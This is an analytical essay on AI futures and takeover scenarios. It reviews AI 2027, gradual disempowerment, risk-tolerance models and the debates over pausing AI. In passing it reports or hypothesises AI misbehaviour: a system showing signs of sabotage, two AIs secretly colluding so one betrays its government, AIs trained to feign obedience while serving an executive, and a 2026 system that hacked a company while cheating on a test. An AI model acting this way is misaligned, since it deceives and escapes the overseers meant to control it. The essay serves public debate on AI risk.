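*AI 2027* includes a happy ending, which Kokotajlo and colleagues told readers not to treat as a recommendation. In this "slowdown" ending, a committee overseeing the leading American company votes 6–4 to slow down after the company's best system shows signs of sabotage. Researchers replace it with a less capable system whose reasoning they can read, then build better ones from it. Superintelligence still arrives about six months later, in April 2028. AI has written most of the evidence that the new system is safe, and the researchers have no time to check it properly because a Chinese rival is close behind.

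The American system turns out to be aligned, but the Chinese one doesn't. The two secretly agree that the Chinese system will betray its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. By about 2030 China has had a bloodless coup, and countries are joining a world government under obvious American control. Disease and poverty decline, people live on a generous basic income, and many drift into consumerism. The scenario offers Americans a comfortable position, but many people elsewhere would reject it.

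Kokotajlo and colleagues found the slowdown ending harder to write than the catastrophic one because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. Plan A changes the starting point and allows about a decade for work that the slowdown ending fits into half a year. This makes successful alignment more plausible but requires far more political cooperation.

### How people could lose influence without a rebellion

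Most of these scenarios treat a hostile machine or the collapse of an agreement as the main threat to stability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their future even if no AI system ever rebelled.

Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. Once AI can do all of this more cheaply, that need disappears, along with much of the pressure to treat people well.

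Kulveit and colleagues trace this through each system:

- In the economy, a firm that keeps human workers and managers loses business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, so does people's share of spending, and firms turn to other customers, including other machine-run firms.
- A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies depends less on its citizens. Some governments that live off oil already show the effect, because they can afford to ignore people whose taxes they don't need.
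- In culture, AI systems come to write, recommend and read most of what circulates. Ideas then spread because they suit machines, whether or not they are good for people.

The systems also affect one another. Machine-run firms can pay for lobbying and persuasive media, which lead to laws that favour more automation. Nobody has to intend this result, and each step may look sensible at the time.

People could get richer while this happened. Suppose human incomes and the machine-run economy start out equal, but human incomes grow by 5 per cent a year and the machine economy by 50 per cent. After ten years people are 63 per cent richer, yet their share of the total has fallen from a half to less than 3 per cent. They can buy more of whatever machines make cheaply, but they may struggle to outbid machines for land and energy, and in the extreme case they could no longer afford to live.

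If everyone owned a share of the machine economy, human incomes would grow with it. Pensioners already live on investments without working, and are not usually considered disempowered. This addresses the loss of wages, but people would still depend on the state to protect their shares. Pensioners can rely on courts and police because their states need the cooperation of millions of working people, many of them the pensioners' own children. If a state no longer needed anyone's cooperation, it could cancel people's shares.

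Another reply is that aligned AI would warn people. Anyone could ask an honest AI adviser whether a new law or business practice would cause them to lose influence, and how to prevent it. Plan A relies heavily on such advisers to improve politics. They would make people much less likely to lose power through ignorance. But competition can push people into choices they know are bad for them as a group, as when fishermen overfish a sea they would all prefer to preserve. So the advisers would also have to help people reach binding agreements, including between countries.

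These replies show that people could avoid gradual disempowerment, at least if alignment works, but not that they would do so by default. A persuasive scenario therefore has to explain what would keep institutions responsive to humans once the institutions no longer needed them. Amodei's servant scenario leaves this mostly unexplained. Salib and Goldstein's proposal might make the problem worse, because AI systems with property rights could accumulate wealth. Plan A's answer is its dividend and protected sovereignty layer, but governments would have to keep both in place until AI takes over enforcement.

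### When a few people hold the power

Obedient AI threatens stability more directly, because whoever controls it could order it to do harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) points out that dictators today depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse to do terrible things. An army of drones wouldn't refuse. AI could also read everyone's messages, identify the disloyal and tailor propaganda to each citizen.

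He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as most likely to misuse it, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one. He wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents.

That line may be hard to hold. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once nobody needs human labour for the economy or for war. In that case, Amodei's coalition of democracies would have won the race but produced its own dictators.

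Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how a small group might take over. An executive could train AI systems to appear to obey the company or the government while secretly working for the executive, and those systems could then build successors with the same loyalty. A president could instead claim formal command of military AI and use it to stay in office. In the slowdown ending, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials holds this power. Its members can all read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes plotting harder. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly either give up its power eventually or seize control for good, and they explore both outcomes.

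Plan A tries to prevent such a committee from forming. Companies must publish how they train their models, and rivals in other countries can catch up, so nobody has a monopoly. Spreading AI among governments helps prevent world conquest, but it doesn't spread AI to citizens, and Amodei notes that several equally matched powers could each still repress their own people.

There is an awkward trade-off between making AI a servant and making it a guardian. A system that obeys every order is only as safe as the person giving the orders, but one that refuses to help with a coup is partly a guardian, because it sometimes overrules a human leader. Plan A openly accepts this in its sovereignty layer. That seems better than pure obedience, but people would have to settle in advance which orders AI should refuse, and they disagree about that in every real constitutional crisis.

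### What would people do?

Even if people kept their power and had everything they needed, we would still have to answer Stuart Russell's question about why anyone would get out of bed. Amodei replies that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't mind. He swims, plays video games and talks to friends without producing anything of economic value. He expects relationships to matter more than work.

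In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that people have solved the practical difficulties, including alignment and politics, and asks what would be left for them to do. He thinks losing paid work would be the smaller problem, because with advanced enough technology much of leisure would lose its practical point too. A retired person today can still exercise to stay fit, study to learn a language or spend a weekend tidying the garden. With that technology, a pill could keep them fit, a device could give them the language, and a robot would do better in the garden.

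Bostrom answers that people could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences, and do things for their own sake, such as listening to music. They could also adopt goals that only their own efforts can achieve, as players do in a game. Taking a helicopter to the summit, for example, doesn't count as climbing the mountain. Some purposes come from other people. If someone asks a friend to sing at their wedding, a better singer is no substitute. Keeping a promise or honouring a dead parent can also require a particular person to act.

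This is a strong reply to the claim that life without necessary work must be empty. But a nurse may value being needed more than anything a game can offer, and would lose something real. Most people might also not choose a worthwhile life even if it were available, as the drift into consumerism in *AI 2027* suggests. Still, humans needn't all agree on one way to live, and societies already include monks, athletes and people who watch television all day. Of the three tests, place now has the best answers, at least for people whose power and income are secure.

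### Aiming for a good position

MacAskill's writing suggests that a scenario needn't describe a final state. He uses the word *viatopia* for a position from which society can steer towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists ways to keep options open, including preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives, delaying decisions about space, making new global institutions explicitly temporary and trying to slow the intelligence explosion.

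A country or company with a brief technological lead could claim resources in space and turn that lead into permanent superiority. A temporary agreement not to claim them would be easier to reach than a permanent division. People who want very different things could all sign it, and later generations could revise it.

This makes the tests easier to pass, because the path only has to reach a safe position and people can accept it without sharing an ideal. Only the ability to notice and correct mistakes has to be stable, so ways of life can change. That also answers the general complaint about utopias that people in 1800 would have designed a bad one for people today.

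But keeping options open requires somebody to stop a government or company from closing them, and that takes a strong treaty, a guardian or a powerful coalition, each with the weaknesses already described. If people merely put off deciding, competition could determine the outcome in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear. MacAskill's approach offers a better goal without providing a way to reach it.

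### Is the lack of a persuasive scenario evidence of danger?

Russell said that nobody he asked could describe how coexistence with superintelligence might work. Plan A now describes it year by year, and Bostrom gives a serious account of how people could find purpose. But no single scenario passes all three tests. Tegmark and Bostrom describe end states but say little about how to reach them. Plan A describes a path, but it depends on unusually wise leaders, and its authors consider it unlikely.

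The most detailed scenarios also become less detailed once superintelligence arrives. Amodei's scenario covers the ten years after AI passes the level of a Nobel laureate. Plan A is mostly about systems roughly as good as top human experts, and the slowdown ending covers life after superintelligence in a few pages. So the missing-scenario claim is right about the period that matters most. It is now fairly easy to imagine humans living well with AI at roughly their own level, but not with AI far beyond them for centuries.

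Writers' failure to produce a persuasive scenario is weak evidence that a good future is impossible. They would probably struggle to describe one even if it were possible, because societies usually find good arrangements by trial and error. Amodei gives the example of hunter-gatherers, who couldn't have explained how a modern economy would feed everyone or what people would find to do in it. Suppose writers had an 80 per cent chance of failing if a good future is possible and a 95 per cent chance if it isn't. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then raise their estimate that a good future is impossible from 50 to only 54 per cent.

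Few people have seriously tried to describe how humans could live well with superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that very few had attempted to describe a plausible path through it, and Amodei thinks both enthusiasts and safety advocates have failed to offer anything inspiring to fight for. Pessimistic scenarios also have gaps, such as how losing control would lead to everyone dying, so it would be unfair to demand more detail from optimists than from pessimists.

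Still, the comparison with hunter-gatherers is less comforting than it looks, because superintelligence might remove two advantages that earlier societies had. Every society that went through a great change still needed most of its people, which gave them some power to demand improvements, and it could usually undo its worst mistakes. Without these advantages, people would have to work out in advance more of what they have so far left to trial and error.

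## How much risk is worth taking without a guarantee?

Without a guarantee of human survival, people still have to decide whether and when to build superintelligence. Survival isn't certain without superintelligence either, so they need to compare the risk of building it with the risks they already face.

### The risk without superintelligence

Natural hazards pose only a small risk of human extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how high that risk could be, given that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of one in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the risk is probably below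 that too. Using the two million years since the genus *Homo* originated lowers the probable limit to one in 870,000. Over a century, these three limits come to about 0.7, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent.

One objection is that only a species that has survived can study its own past. In their simplest model of this bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that correcting for it raises the limits on extinction risk by less than a factor of two. This is because a species that survived a high extinction risk by luck would usually have a short history.

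We can't use this record to estimate the risk from dangers our ancestors didn't face. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in 1,000 from nuclear war, the same from climate change, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 10 from unaligned AI. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 0.55 per cent from nuclear war (higher than Ord's figure) and 1 per cent from engineered pathogens (lower than Ord's). Like the figures for AI, these are personal judgements.

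The natural risk of extinction alone is no reason to hurry. At one in 87,000 a year, it would take about 870 years to add up to 1 per cent. The case for accepting a sizeable risk from superintelligence depends on its other possible benefits, such as protection from human-made dangers, much greater wealth and much longer lives.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

Economists can estimate how much people value their lives from what they pay to avoid small risks of death. By these estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Jones (2023) uses this ratio in *The A.I. Dilemma* to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth.

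In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The model values life at six times consumption, so a 1 per cent risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so the society should use the AI. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the loss would be 12 per cent and the society should never start. Jones made up these risks to illustrate the trade-off.

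As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and staying alive is worth more dollars. The society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the society uses AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times as rich and runs a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, and the society stops after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

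In Jones's second model, there is a single risk at the start, and AI can also halve the yearly death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Unlimited consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
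| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The limit for unlimited consumption is only 7.1 per cent because well-being has a ceiling when γ is 2. Suppose well-being is 6 today on a scale where death is 0. No amount of consumption can raise it above 7, so a person should risk at most one-seventh, or about 14 per cent, to reach 7 immediately. Ordinary growth would provide much of that gain anyway, which halves the limit.

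This ceiling doesn't apply to longer life, because extra years of life and the risk of losing them are measured in the same units. So the acceptable risk depends much more on how much AI improves medicine than on whether growth is fast or infinite, at least if γ is 2 or more.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption with γ at 2 falls from 7 to 3 per cent without longer lives, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent with them, because every later generation also lives longer. The 91 per cent figure assumes that nobody would ever reach those lifespans without taking this gamble. If ordinary medicine could achieve them within a century or two, distant generations would gain little from a gamble that could prevent them from existing.

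The model also leaves out the option of waiting while the technology gets safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended it to include pauses. A correction to Houlden's code in August 2025 showed that a temporary pause is sometimes the best choice.

### Bostrom's case for an early launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that most people alive today would gain from building superintelligence fairly soon, though his 2014 book did much to make people worry about it. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

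His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. An average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at launch is x, launching then gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

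That figure depends heavily on the inputs. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent. The calculation counts a year of life a thousand years from now as much as one lived next year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium value, his formulas give a limit of 44 per cent, or 72 per cent if life after superintelligence is also twice as good.

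Most of the paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but about one person in 40 dies each year. Someone maximising expected years of life should launch once another year of safety work would no longer make up for those deaths. In Bostrom's basic timing model, without discounting, that point comes when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the present death rate of 0.025, m₁ is the death rate after launch of about 0.0007, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk.

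| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The wait worth making is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate speed. If the work achieves almost nothing, waiting for it gains little, and if it is very fast, the wait is short.

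Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He advises developing the capability quickly, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." But a company would have to pause when pausing would hurt it most, and he notes that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their rivals. The plan also depends on a finished system being safe to study. In July 2026, an OpenAI system well short of superintelligence hacked into another company while trying to cheat on a test.

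### Whose future counts?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. He replied in the paper's online discussion that he wouldn't call this the correct view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about risks from AI, also cares about future generations, which greatly changes how much risk is worth taking. In *Full speed ahead!*, he thinks Bostrom should take more responsibility for choosing to publish the half of the analysis that leaves them out first.

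Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best wait is eight months. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, the deaths of individuals during the delay don't count against waiting. The only reason to hurry is that something else might wipe humanity out first. Ord's figures imply a risk of about 7 per cent a century from everything except AI. If a successful superintelligence would end those other dangers, the best wait is more than 30 years, until the risk from AI is about 0.7 per cent. If natural hazards were the only other danger, it would be about 70 years.

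Even this view doesn't call for waiting until the risk is zero. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the same two dangers and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warns that it would be rational for people who mainly value their own survival to accept more risk, so better safety techniques might encourage them to launch AGI sooner.

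Risk aversion is another reason to reject a limit as high as 97 per cent. Few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. Bostrom allows for this by making later years of life worth less than earlier ones, using a value from health economics. But the adjustment is mild, since someone with that attitude would still accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Häggström suspects that ordinary people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, but his guess seems closer than Bostrom's adjustment to how people treat risks to their lives.

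The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Häggström thinks that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority. A majority vote would still leave a conflict, because people differ in how much they stand to lose. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. A delay could take away an 80-year-old's only chance of a much longer life, possibly without their consent.

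### Calls to stop or slow down

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last at least until there was strong public support for developing it and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signers.

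The first condition is easier to meet than a proof of safety, which nobody can provide for a system acting in the open world. But the statement doesn't specify how many scientists would have to agree, or how low they would have to judge the risk. The second condition addresses Häggström's demand for consent, but leaves open which publics would count and how to measure their support.

A month later, Andrea Miotti (2025) argued for a ban in *The AI Ban We Need*, citing the recovery of the ozone layer as an example of countries quickly coming together to stop a threat to humanity. This shows that global bans can work. But manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with others that did the same job, while a country that gives up superintelligence has no equivalent substitute.

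By autumn 2026, people much closer to the companies were asking for delay. Irving, who puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 per cent, argued for an immediate pause, according to *Media Monitor*. He thinks fewer than ten people, mainly the heads of AI companies and the leaders of a few countries, might be enough to arrange a slowdown.

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, or at least a substantial slowdown. They expect AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027, and say that companies aren't on course to align it. They warn that letting a misaligned system design its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself, so an American company that rushed ahead might not keep its lead.

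Dario Amodei changed his position in 2026. In January he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable, because authoritarian countries would continue. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He doesn't propose a full stop, and says progress would still seem fast. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

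His plan has three parts. Leading companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The American government might waive antitrust rules so companies could agree on safety standards. Democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so China didn't speed up while American companies slowed down. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly committed to the first part, which is the only one a company can carry out alone.

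Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the proposal. A general slowdown might help the leader keep its place. The proposal could still be right, but this is a good reason for someone outside the industry to set the pace.

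### The case for continuing

The strongest reason to continue is the number of lives that faster medical progress could save. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. A very generous assumption is that superintelligence would end all of these deaths on the day it arrived. The world has a little over 8 billion people, so a year's delay that cut the chance of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point would then save as many of them as would die because of the delay.

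Someone who shares Irving's estimate of 50 per cent will think that a year of safety work could easily reduce the risk enough to make up for a year's delay. But the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. Counting only people alive today, even removing that risk entirely wouldn't make up for the delay.

Amodei also argues that if careful companies don't build the technology, authoritarian powers might get it instead. This argument has some force, but it can also trap well-meaning companies in a race. Suppose two companies each believe that their own system would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and the other's 20 per cent. Each then thinks the world would be safer if it finished first. If they hurry and both risks rise to 30 per cent, each would have done better, even by its own estimates, to let its rival take its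 time and accept the 20 per cent risk. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, said that many colleagues felt trapped in this kind of race.

The same reasoning applies between countries. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those irrelevant. The value of winning therefore depends on alignment, and racing leaves less time to work on it.

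Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret or military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI could advance explosively when the pause ended. The pause might never end, or governments might build an oppressive system to enforce it. A company that uses its lead to slow down avoids many of these problems, but it can pause only until a rival catches up. An international agreement could last longer but would need inspectors, and countries would have to trust that nobody had a hidden data centre. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were evenly matched, both sides might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest centres were idle.

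Some of these dangers come more from badly designed pauses than from pausing in general. A time limit, for example, makes a permanent ban less likely, and an agreement that covers military projects gives companies less reason to move their work into them. Cheating is harder to deal with, because a country that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong reason to cheat as well.

### Facts or values?

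Whether AI could kill everyone is a factual question, though a hard one. Philip Ball denies that it could. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom; a person can want safer AI without expecting extinction. Other factual questions include how quickly safety research reduces the risk, whether inspectors could catch a secret project, and how soon superintelligence would lengthen lives. The last of these matters a great deal in both Jones's model and Bostrom's.

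Häggström and Bostrom differ mainly over values. They could agree on every number and still disagree about how much to weigh people who don't yet exist, or whether a gain in expected years can justify a gamble that most people would refuse. A change in values alone accounts for the difference between a wait of eight months and one of more than 30 years.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI is like a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. Häggström could accept that and still say that the builders have no right to take even a reduced risk on everyone else's behalf.

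The factual questions may matter more for what to do next. If the risk is near 50 per cent and a year of work would cut it by a tenth, the best wait under Bostrom's own formula is nine years, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. To persuade that person to pause, Irving would have to convince them of the size of the risk and show that the pause could be maintained.
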